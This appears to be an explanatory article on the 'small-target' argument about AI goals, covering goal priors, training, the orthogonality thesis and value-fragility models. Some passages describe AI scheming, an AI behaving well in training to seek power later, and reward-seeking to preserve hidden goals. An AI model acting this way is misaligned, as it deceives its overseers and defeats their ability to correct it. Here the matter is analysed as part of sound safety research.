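# The small-target argument about AI goals and the goal distribution that training produces

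## The argument and its parts

In AI safety, the small-target argument is that an advanced AI will probably not end up with goals humans could live with, because an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and only a tiny share of them would be acceptable. The argument grew out of early writing on AI risk about the space of possible minds. People who expect advanced AI to end badly still use it, sometimes by remarking that good goals are a "narrow target". It requires no facts about any particular AI system, which makes it attractive to people who want to reason about systems nobody has built yet, but is also why critics distrust it.

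Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. There is a space of possible goals, and it is enormous.
2. The acceptable goals fill only a tiny fraction of that space.
3. An AI's goal is in effect a draw from that space.
4. So an AI's goal is unlikely to be acceptable.

The first step is mostly harmless. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, calculates that if building a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are at least $2^{1,000,000,000}$ distinct designs. Many designs may share one goal, so there could be far fewer goals than designs. The count alone also doesn't justify pessimism, since a space this big may well have room for well-behaved minds. The entry concludes only that a claim about every possible AI has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one AI has some property has that many chances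 to be true. The step leaves open how to describe goals and in how many independent ways they can differ, and the effect of dimension on the argument depends on the number of independent ways.

Step two depends on how strict the test of acceptability is, including whether a near miss still leaves people well off and what job the AI is there to do. It also depends on whether almost every goal gives an AI a reason to take control away from people. If so, almost every goal is dangerous and step two holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the best-known statement of the underlying idea, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is that certain intermediate aims help with "a wide range of final goals". In the discussion under *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one commenter objects that it is a huge leap from "a wide range" to "vast majority",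 and that the larger claim ignores bounded goals, which an AI can satisfy completely with limited means. Another participant answers that the larger claim is true. Even if a wide range of goals is dangerous, acceptable goals could still fill half the space of possible goals.

Most of the dispute is about step three. Some people justify it by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. Others propose a mechanism. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a sufficiently capable agent will seek maximum reward during training whatever its long-term goals are, because doing so preserves those goals. On this account, all such agents behave identically in training, so selecting for high reward puts no pressure on their goals, which come out random. Even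 if that is right, random goals need not be evenly spread. Whatever shaped the network before it became capable enough to seek reward for this reason may have made some goals much more likely than others.

The step also has a looser version. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) allows that one's confidence need not be proportional to a count of possible goals. He worries that a very wide variety of goals would give an AI reason to scheme, and that nobody knows enough about training to be confident of having avoided them. This version yields no number, but it requires much weaker assumptions. Which version is defensible depends on what sort of functions training makes a network compute, whether human data pulls goals toward human concepts, and how often training produces a goal that merely resembles the intended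 one.

Step four inherits all of this, and it also needs a rule for turning the fraction in step two into a probability. That rule requires some definitions.

### Goals, goal space and the target

In this argument, a goal is the ranking of outcomes that best predicts what a system will do in both new and familiar situations. Goal space is the set of all goals an AI could have, given a chosen way of describing them.

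Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make this precise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They describe the world as a set of states and a goal as a reward vector, which gives each state a number. An agent acts on a goal if it always takes the action with the highest expected reward under that vector. Goal space is the set of all reward vectors, so it has one dimension for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward vector under which the trained agent would take the best action in every state it visited during training.

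Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of the level. The compatible set includes both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. An agent with either goal would behave the same way in training. So on this definition, training rules out some goals but leaves more than one, and it is a further question which of these the agent has, if it has exactly one.

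Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish goal realism, the view that an AI's goal is a real component that explains its behaviour, from goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. They are reductionists, so they deny that there is a further fact about the goal beyond these patterns. They support this with an imagined hospital planning system in which a language model proposes a number of operation plans and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system contains an explicit objective, "minimise the odds of a lawsuit", but the plan the hospital gets depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If the search runs through an enormous number of plans, the winner is likely to be one that fools the second program, such as an instruction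 to keep cleaning the surgical room and never operate.

The predictive definition above works for both reductionists and realists about goals, but the choice between these views changes what step one is about. For a reductionist, goal space is only a redescription of the space of possible behaviours, so any evidence about how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs bears directly on the argument. For a realist, such evidence might not bear directly on it, since two systems could behave alike for years and have different goals.

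Calling a set of goals a "tiny fraction" of goal space requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to each region of a space. The obvious measure is the number of entries for a finite list of goals and volume for reward vectors, but other measures are possible, and the results depend on the choice. For example, doubling every number in a reward vector does not change the agent's choices, so infinitely many vectors describe the same way of acting, and a measure on vectors need not match a measure on ways of acting.

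The target is the set of goals that would be acceptable for an AI to have, and the target volume is the fraction of goal space that the target fills under a stated measure. "Acceptable" needs a threshold. Thorstad notes that misalignment is usually defined as having goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. By that standard, a system that valued people's drinking green tea very slightly too much would be misaligned. A target that excluded such a system would be tiny, but missing it would hardly matter. Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs a much stronger definition of misalignment. He suggests two candidates: the AI gives far too little weight to the badness of some ways of disempowering people, or it values something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that badness.

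Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a different test in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if an AI is able to reshape the world, people can flourish afterwards only if flourishing people are part of the outcome it most prefers among those it can reach. Giving the AI some good values is not enough. An AI with no particular interest in human flourishing but a firm aversion to taking control from anyone could pass Thorstad's test and still fail theirs. Targets in the same goal space can therefore be quite different in size, so a claim that the target is tiny means little unless its author specifies which target they mean.

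### The formula and a toy case

The remaining term, the goal prior, is the probability distribution over goals that a training process would produce, before anyone examines the resulting model. One can picture it as the share of models that would end up with each goal if the same training process were run many times from different random starting points. In practice, people have to estimate it by argument because, as Thorstad points out, even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

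Write $T$ for the target and $p(g)$ for the probability that the goal prior gives to a goal $g$. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sum_{g \in T} p(g)$$

The formula sums the goal prior over the target, or integrates it if goals vary continuously. The target's volume does not appear in the formula.

If the goal prior is uniform, the probability of an acceptable goal equals the target volume. Suppose there are $N$ goals, $K$ of them acceptable, and size is measured by counting. The target volume is then $K/N$. A uniform prior gives each goal probability $1/N$, so the $K$ acceptable goals have total probability $K/N$. A non-uniform prior might also match the target volume for one particular target, but only the uniform prior does so for every target.

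Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only one is acceptable. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting the acceptable one is 0.1%. If training instead has a 50% chance of producing the acceptable goal, with the rest spread evenly over the other 999, each of those has a chance of about 0.05%. The target is 0.1% of the possible goals in both cases, but training is 500 times as likely to hit it in the second.

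Concentration can also lower the chance of an acceptable goal. If half the probability goes to a goal that looked right in training but isn't, and the other half is spread evenly over all other goals, including the acceptable one, the chance falls to about 0.05%, half of what the even draw gave. Showing that the goal prior is far from uniform blocks the inference from volume to probability, but showing that a good outcome is likely also requires knowing which goals the prior favors.

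The size of the space still matters because it determines how strongly a process must favour an acceptable goal to be likely to produce one. If we use Arbital's number and assume for simplicity that each design is its own goal and only one is acceptable, a 50% chance requires a process that favours this goal by a factor of $2^{999,999,999}$ over an even draw. But enormous factors are routine for processes that aim at something. A typist who copies out a page of 2,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, has picked one string out of more than $10^{2,800}$. We can therefore conclude little from the size of the factor until we know how the process works.

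The toy case also shows how much the target volume depends on the measure. Splitting the acceptable goal into ten variants that differ only in tone, and counting each one separately, gives a target of 10 entries out of 1,009. This raises the target volume from 0.1% to about 1%, though nothing about any AI has changed.

### How a model gets its dispositions

In practice, the process that matters is the training of large AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. A model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. Training uses gradient descent. When the model makes errors, an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would reduce them, makes that change, and repeats.

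In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, these are mostly text that people wrote. Pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled role.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't.

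Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and code. In a review of 2025 excerpted in Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it as the new major stage of training and wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look to humans like reasoning.

Developers choose the data, the examples and the rewards, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. No one writes a goal into the weights at any stage, so whatever goals the finished model has are a by-product of this process. Step three treats an AI's goal as a draw, and the draw consists of this whole process.

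Belrose and Pope make the main reply to the small-target argument, which is that training does not draw evenly from goal space, because gradient descent shapes a model to fit its data. They argue that because so much of that data is human writing and human judgement, training is more likely to produce goals close to human concepts, and so the fraction of goal space that the target occupies is a poor guide to the chance of hitting it.

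## The space of possible minds in early writing on AI risk

Belrose and Pope's reply raises the question of who, if anyone, claimed that training draws evenly from goal space. The picture behind the small-target argument, a vast space of possible minds with human minds in one small corner, is older than today's AI systems, and people have used it for three purposes. Some use it to warn against assuming that an AI will think like a person. Others use it to claim that, for almost any goal, there could be a mind that pursues it. The small-target argument needs the stronger claim that bad goals are probable. Someone can accept the warning and the possibility claim but reject the probability claim, because the range of possible goals doesn't determine how likely each one is.

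### Sloman's structured space

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper called "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to survey the abilities of different systems, including people, animals and machines, and then work out what produces those abilities. He wanted them to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without them. He expected the space to have "many discontinuities" and "not two but many extremes", with devices as simple as thermostats near one of them.

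Sloman proposed a classification without sizes or probabilities, so it can't be used to work out what fraction of minds has a given property. In a later talk, *Can We Design a Mind*, Sloman (2002) opposed the view that evolved minds are a randomly generated tangle of mechanisms that happen to work, and argued that the possible designs form a space with an intelligible structure. If he is right, some designs are much easier to reach than others from a given starting point, and drawing minds uniformly at random ignores this difference.

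### The human dot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute now called MIRI, did the most to bring the idea of a space of possible minds into writing on AI risk. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) examines how AI psychology is likely to differ from human psychology and how far those differences depend on design decisions. Its chapter on anthropomorphism has sections titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait" and "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", so its warning against imagining AI as human covers frightening stories as well as comforting ones. Yudkowsky thought designers could influence an AI's goals, so he did not treat those goals as a random draw.

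*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter circulated as a draft two years before it appeared in a book, gave a biological basis for the warning against assuming that an AI would think like a person. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only one individual in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ has the whole adaptation. A gene that helps only in the presence of other genes gives no reliable advantage until those others are common, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People therefore differ in details but share the same basic mental equipment, which is why they can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place.

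Yudkowsky argues that AIs don't share the evolutionary process that makes humans similar to each other. He points out that the enzyme ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He describes a map in which a tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest is the space of minds in general. He concludes that this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

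He also cites experimental evidence that people anthropomorphize without meaning to. In a 1996 study, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave stories about God to people who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other participants did the same, to a lesser degree, with stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole planet. This is decent evidence for the warning, since it shows that people's guesses about AI minds are unreliable. But if a guess that AIs will be friendly is unreliable, that is not evidence that they will be hostile.

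### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the idea of a space of possible minds is a June 2008 blog post, now on the website Read the Sequences as *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. In its map of that space, humans are a dot inside a region of "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than people but still recognisably people. A larger region around that one contains everything such minds might grow into, and outside it are all the other possible minds, including most possible AIs.

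Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify completely in a trillion bits or less. There are up to about $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ of them, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. Each is another chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind has some property to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do it. Arbital later repeated this argument with a smaller number.

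To see how strong this is, suppose each of $N$ minds independently has a small probability $q$ of being an exception to some universal claim. The chance that the claim survives is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

With $N$ this large, the chance is practically zero even if $q$ is one in $10^{100}$. But minds are not independent trials. For example, no mind within the bound can store more than a trillion bits in its initial design, however many minds there are. Yudkowsky allows for this by limiting his conclusion to logically consistent properties. The huge number is a good reason to distrust a universal claim that rests only on someone's failure to imagine an exception, but it is no reason to doubt a claim that has been proved.

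The argument also doesn't depend on what fraction of minds is dangerous. If all but one of the $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ minds were kind to people, "all minds are kind" would be false and "some mind is unkind" would be true. The same would hold if only one were kind. So the 2008 post supports the warning and the possibility claim, but it contains no estimate of how common acceptable minds are and no claim that developers will pick a mind at random. Yudkowsky says the size of the space matters because it forces people to discuss what a particular mind will do as a result of how it is built.

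The entry on Arbital adds that people may still ask what most minds are like. An answer could be stated as a probability, but that requires a way of measuring the space, and the obvious ways have problems. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as programs, and so as whole numbers, and proves that there are infinitely many of them if their length is unlimited. Given a mind whose favourite number is $N$, one can make a different mind by copying it and changing the favourite number to $N+1$, and this can be repeated forever. An even draw from an infinite list is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one, but they would add up to infinity if each item had the same positive probability and to zero if each had probability zero.

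Yampolskiy also observes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived make up a small, fixed part of this infinite set, and that minds designed by human engineers occupy only a tiny region too. Every AI anyone has to worry about will come from that second region, and the small size of the human region is little evidence of how far apart the two regions are.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

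Nick Bostrom gave the possibility claim its standard form in 2012. *The Superintelligent Will* describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, he writes, but they are close neighbours in that space. He expects an AI to be less like humans than a space alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

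Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition lets him answer the objection that a truly rational being would see that counting sand is pointless. Even if that is so, a being could be excellent at planning without being rational in that richer sense. He accepts some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

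The orthogonality thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent AI will not necessarily discover the right values by itself. It is not a claim about which goals are likely, and it allows a superintelligence that cares about people just as it allows one that doesn't. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one liked.

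Bostrom does make a separate claim that bears on probability. He says that building a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" than building one that values human welfare. He makes a similar comparison between simple goals and humanlike values earlier in the paper. These claims concern how hard each kind of AI is to build, not how many goals of each kind exist. They are plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, since a few lines of code can define the digits of pi but nobody knows how to define human welfare. Bostrom restated the thesis for a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Readers who remember only the thesis can easily conclude that it makes bad goals likely, when that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about difficulty.

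### Choosing a mind and sampling one

One objection to the probability claim is that designers choose minds rather than sampling them at random. Readers raised it in 2012, when the 2008 post was rerun. One argued that programs that simulate torture are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so there was no point in worrying about them until someone could estimate the odds. Another replied that the odds have almost nothing to do with how much of the space such programs fill, because someone might build one on purpose, or through a comparatively tiny error while trying to build a friendly AI, rather than by picking a program at random.

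In this exchange, the argument from a small region served to reassure people, because any specific disaster fills only a tiny part of the space. The same is true of any specific good outcome. The small-target argument avoids this problem only by comparing the acceptable goals with all other goals combined, and it still needs a reason to think that training spreads its probability over those other goals.

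Yudkowsky had already written in 2006 that the task is to choose a particular mind. He defines an optimization process as "a system which hits small targets in large search spaces", and his example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no arrangement of the car's atoms makes a working vehicle, and assembling molecules at random would take many times the age of the universe to produce one. Toyota makes Corollas anyway because its engineers aim at the target, like the typist copying out a page. Yudkowsky uses the target's small size to measure how much work the designer has to do.

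He applies the same reasoning to prediction. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers nevertheless make chips that multiply reliably, because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. So someone can understand one carefully chosen mind without understanding minds in general. In 2010, researchers at MIRI likewise described the problem as reaching into the space of possible minds and selecting an AI that prefers to be friendly. An earlier paper, *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006), also left it to designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations.

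The philosopher Colin Allen thought this account of design was too simple. In a reply printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he agrees that engineering explores only a tiny fraction of design space, but says that engineers start with inherited designs as well as a target. They modify these designs through cycles of testing and refinement, with no guarantee of getting the best result. He adds that the risks may depend on whether advanced AI develops from, say, self-driving cars or military robots. If Allen is right, people who want to estimate the goal prior should study the designs and methods engineers have, since these determine which part of the space they can reach.

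None of this shows that designers will choose well. Yudkowsky worried in 2006 that researchers would build an AI by piling up algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how they worked together, and would believe without good grounds that it was friendly. The best case for the probability claim in these early texts combines this worry with the Corolla example. People hit tiny targets only when something steers them there, and researchers who steer toward capability may not be steering toward good goals at all. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" adds that coming close may not be enough. This version of the argument needs evidence that whatever makes an AI capable exerts little pull toward acceptable goals, but it doesn't depend on every possible mind being equally likely.

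### Descent from human culture

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AIs will be descendants of human culture and won't come from a remote part of the space of possible minds. He expects people to design and select AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, so that they can take on roles that humans already fill. He grants that future AIs will differ from people in many ways, but he attributes much of the current alarm to an instinctive fear of the "other", which leads people to compare AIs to an invasion by hostile aliens.

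Yudkowsky thinks human instinct makes people imagine AIs as more human than they are, while Hanson thinks it makes people imagine them as more alien than they are. Experiments like Barrett and Keil's support Yudkowsky's view of how people picture an unfamiliar mind, but they are not evidence about how developers will build one.

Hanson's view bears directly on the goal prior, because it identifies a process that would concentrate AIs in one part of the space. Its weak point is the step from roles to goals. An AI can fill an accountant's role without caring about anything an accountant cares about, because employers would select for good accounts and many different goals would produce them. Descent from human culture also doesn't guarantee acceptable goals, since that culture has produced conquerors as well as nurses. But it does give a reason to expect goals that people would at least recognise,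 whereas the size of the space alone gives no reason to expect either recognisable or unrecognisable goals.

### What changed when AIs began to learn from human text

The texts by Sloman, Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed here all predate large models trained on human writing, and the ways they considered of predicting an AI's goals reflect this. Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goal they meant to give it. If it is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If neither applies, one can ask which intermediate aims would serve almost any goal. A language model doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because its developers do not write its goals down and it learns from human writing without copying anyone's brain.

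The warning against anthropomorphism needs the most revision. Yudkowsky argued that people resemble each other because they share genes, which AIs lack. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the comparison with the petunia fits them much less well than it fits AIs in general. This training also makes it easier to anthropomorphize them by mistake. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, so we would expect a successful model to produce humanlike sentences whether or not the process behind them is humanlike.

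Facts about how developers train their models don't affect the possibility claim, which is about what is logically possible, but they do affect Bostrom's claim about difficulty. Defining human welfare in code is hopeless, but a language model learns a great deal about what people value before anyone tries to give it a role. Making it care about nothing except the digits of pi might take considerable extra work. Knowing what people value may or may not make a model more likely to adopt human values as its own goals.

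The objection that designers choose minds is weaker in one respect than it was in 2012, when a reader could imagine a programmer typing in a goal. Goals are now a by-product of training, which is close to the path that Yudkowsky described in 2006. Training also starts from a random point, which adds some chance, but only within one process, and nobody has shown that this process ranges over anything like the whole space of possible minds. Yudkowsky himself now relies on a different argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares base their pessimism on what training does to an AI's preferences.

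## Why a near miss can count as a miss

Training is unlikely to give an AI exactly the goals its developers intend, so the size of the target depends on what happens when the goals are slightly wrong. If a slightly wrong goal still leads to a good future, there is a range of acceptable goals around the best ones, and developers only have to get close. The target is tiny if a slightly wrong goal is about as bad as a completely wrong one.

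Whether a near miss counts as a miss matters even to people who reject the idea that training draws goals evenly from all possible goals. Belrose and Pope expect training to produce goals close to human concepts, but that helps only if close is good enough. Those who think close is not good enough usually appeal to value fragility, the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values leads to outcomes that are nearly worthless by the right values.

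### Yudkowsky's examples

The usual source for the claim is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that any future not shaped by goals with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". That sentence leaves open how detailed the inheritance must be. To show that a near miss can also lead to such a future, he imagines powerful minds that have almost all human values but lack one.

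A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

One objection is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky answers that only a limited amount of exploration is useful. An agent that will face the same choice thousands of times should try the options until it finds a good one and then stick with it. He thinks the human wish for steady novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. He also doesn't count on a superintelligence to correct its own values, because the standard for judging them mistaken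 exists only in human brains.

He claims only that more than one kind of small change would be fatal, not that all would be. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value, and adds that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those few. This suggests a target that is wide in most directions and very narrow in a few. How hard it is to hit then depends on how many narrow directions there are and how likely training is to go wrong along one of them, and we can't learn either from a handful of thought experiments.

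Yudkowsky has also compared a goal system to a phone number. If you dial nine of his ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to him, and he thinks getting 90% of a goal system right likewise doesn't secure 90% of the value. But phone companies assign neighbouring numbers to unrelated people. With map coordinates, a mistake in the last digit puts you a few houses away, while a mistake in the first puts you in another country. The comparison assumes that values work like phone numbers rather than map coordinates, which is the point in dispute.

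### Leaving one value out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Each state of the world has several attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to score better on the proxy, as far as physical limits allow.

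"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible level might still be tolerable, so this isn't yet a disaster. A second theorem gives the conditions for one. Pick any level of human utility, however low. Optimizing the proxy will eventually take the person below it if two conditions hold:

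- The set of feasible states at or above any given utility is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can make up for endless losses on one attribute with endless gains on another.
- The omitted attribute is able to fall far enough.

The theorem also implies that if the first condition fails, the robot can optimize at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible without permanently lowering utility.

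A small example shows how the conditions work. Suppose there are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, human utility is $x+y$, and the physical limit is

$$e^x + e^y \le 2$$

The world starts at $x=y=0$, and the robot cares only about $x$. If it lowers $y$ to $-10$, it can raise $x$ to about 0.69, and utility falls to about $-9.3$. Lowering $y$ to $-100$ raises $x$ by only another 0.00002, but the robot does it anyway because it accepts any loss in $y$ for any gain in $x$. Utility then falls to about $-99.3$. If the limit were $x+y\le 0$ instead, each unit decrease in $y$ would allow a one-unit increase in $x$, and utility would stay at zero however far the robot lowered $y$.

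Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, utility can climb to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually dropped below its starting level whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy. In this version, users end up only a little worse off than they started, because well-being can't go below zero. The outcome can be ruinous only if something people care about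 can get very bad.

### Caring about everything at the wrong rates

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a criticism of this model that Neth published the same year. Neth found the result insightful but objected that it covers only proxies that leave an attribute out completely. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. The objection is especially relevant to AIs trained on human writing, which is full of references to boredom, friendship and suffering. Such an AI seems more likely to give one of these the wrong weight than to leave it out completely.

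Cross and colleagues study this case and two others with the same basic setup. Researchers train an agent until its value function $g$ passes some test of similarity to the human value function $f$, then deploy it to optimize the world. An optimizer is a rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for each state of the world and an amount of optimizing power $k$, and returns new probabilities. When $k$ is zero, the probabilities stay the same. Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of $g$, and as $k$ grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states at or near the top of $g$'s ranking.

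A value function is catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every such optimizer, expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as power grows. It is $\eta$-catastrophic if expected human value always ends up at or below some number $\eta$ that is less than the best possible value. Both definitions are demanding, since a goal that leads to ruin under only some optimizers doesn't qualify.

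In the case closest to Neth's criticism, the agent's values increase with every attribute people care about, but it may trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. The relevant states are on the frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people value some frontier state at $\eta$ or less. The authors imagine a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One extreme of the frontier is a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody, and some value function that increases with both attributes ranks that state first.

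The damage from a near miss depends on how human values combine. Suppose two attributes $a$ and $b$ can't be negative and must satisfy $a^2+b^2\le 1$. If people value $2a+b$ and the agent values $a+2b$, the agent chooses a state worth 80% as much to people as the best one. The worst state on the frontier $a^2+b^2=1$ is worth about 45% as much as the best, so no agent that values both attributes can do more damage.

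Now suppose that people need both attributes, and value $(a+0.01)(b+0.01)$. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view of consciousness, that without it the other goods are worth almost nothing. The worst frontier state is then worth about 2% of the best. An agent that values $a+2b$ still achieves about 80% of the best value, and one that weights $b$ ten times as heavily as $a$ achieves about 21%. On this curved frontier, an agent loses most of the value only if its weights are grossly wrong.

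That changes if the frontier is a straight line, with $a+b\le 1$. An agent that values $a+1.01b$ puts everything into $b$, and the result is worth about 4% of the best outcome. Its weights are almost equal, as they should be, but its goal doesn't reflect that people need both things. This is the kind of proxy Neth had in mind, which includes every attribute but is too simple.

An outcome can have the lowest human value only if the feasible region has an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues call such shapes possible but not very natural, and they think shapes that rule out even partial catastrophes are equally unnatural.

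### One wrong value in four

The paper's other two cases test similarity by sampling. In the simpler one, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent's and people's value functions each assign every state a number from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (perfect). The agent passes if the two functions differ in no more than a fraction $\beta$ of the states.

If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass exactly when $\beta$ is at least one divided by the number of states, which means a single error is enough. For example, an agent that rates the worst state as perfect, but values every other state as people do, will bring about the worst state if it has enough power.

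If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic agent has to undervalue all of those as well as overvaluing the worst state. So if people assign at least three different values, such an agent can pass exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states}+1}{\text{number of states}}$$

With 1,000 states of which 50 are perfect, a miss takes 51 errors, or errors on 5.1% of the states. The less picky people are, the more error they can tolerate.

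The authors illustrate the single-error case with a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls a switch for each. People prefer both trains to go straight. If one turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
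| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test that allows a quarter of its values to be wrong. How much harm it does depends on its optimizing power. One optimizer in the paper, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability $p(x)$ by $e^{kg(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{kg(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{kg(y)}}$$

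If the four states start out equally likely, this gives the following results.

| Power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had the right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The error does little harm at low power, where the agent isn't much use anyway, but at high power the same error turns a nearly ideal outcome into a nearly certain crash. The test gets harder to design as the number of switches grows, because it would have to guarantee that the agent is right about every configuration, and 20 switches have about a million.

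However, this agent is a near miss only if we count the states it gets wrong and ignore how wrong it is about them. Giving a train crash a perfect score is close to the largest possible error on a single state.

The third case in the paper partly accounts for the size of errors. A state of the world is a point in a continuous space, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The human and agent value functions are both continuous and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent passes if the probability that the two values differ by more than $\alpha$ in a randomly sampled state is less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every human value function, and every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, however small, a catastrophic agent can pass.

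The proof is a version of the railway example. It starts with the human value function and adds a thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent rates that state as perfect. It also makes some smaller adjustments elsewhere. If the spike is thin enough, samples almost never land on it, but a powerful optimizer will find it. For example, if the spike covers a billionth of the sampled probability, researchers checking a million random states have about a 0.1% chance of noticing it.

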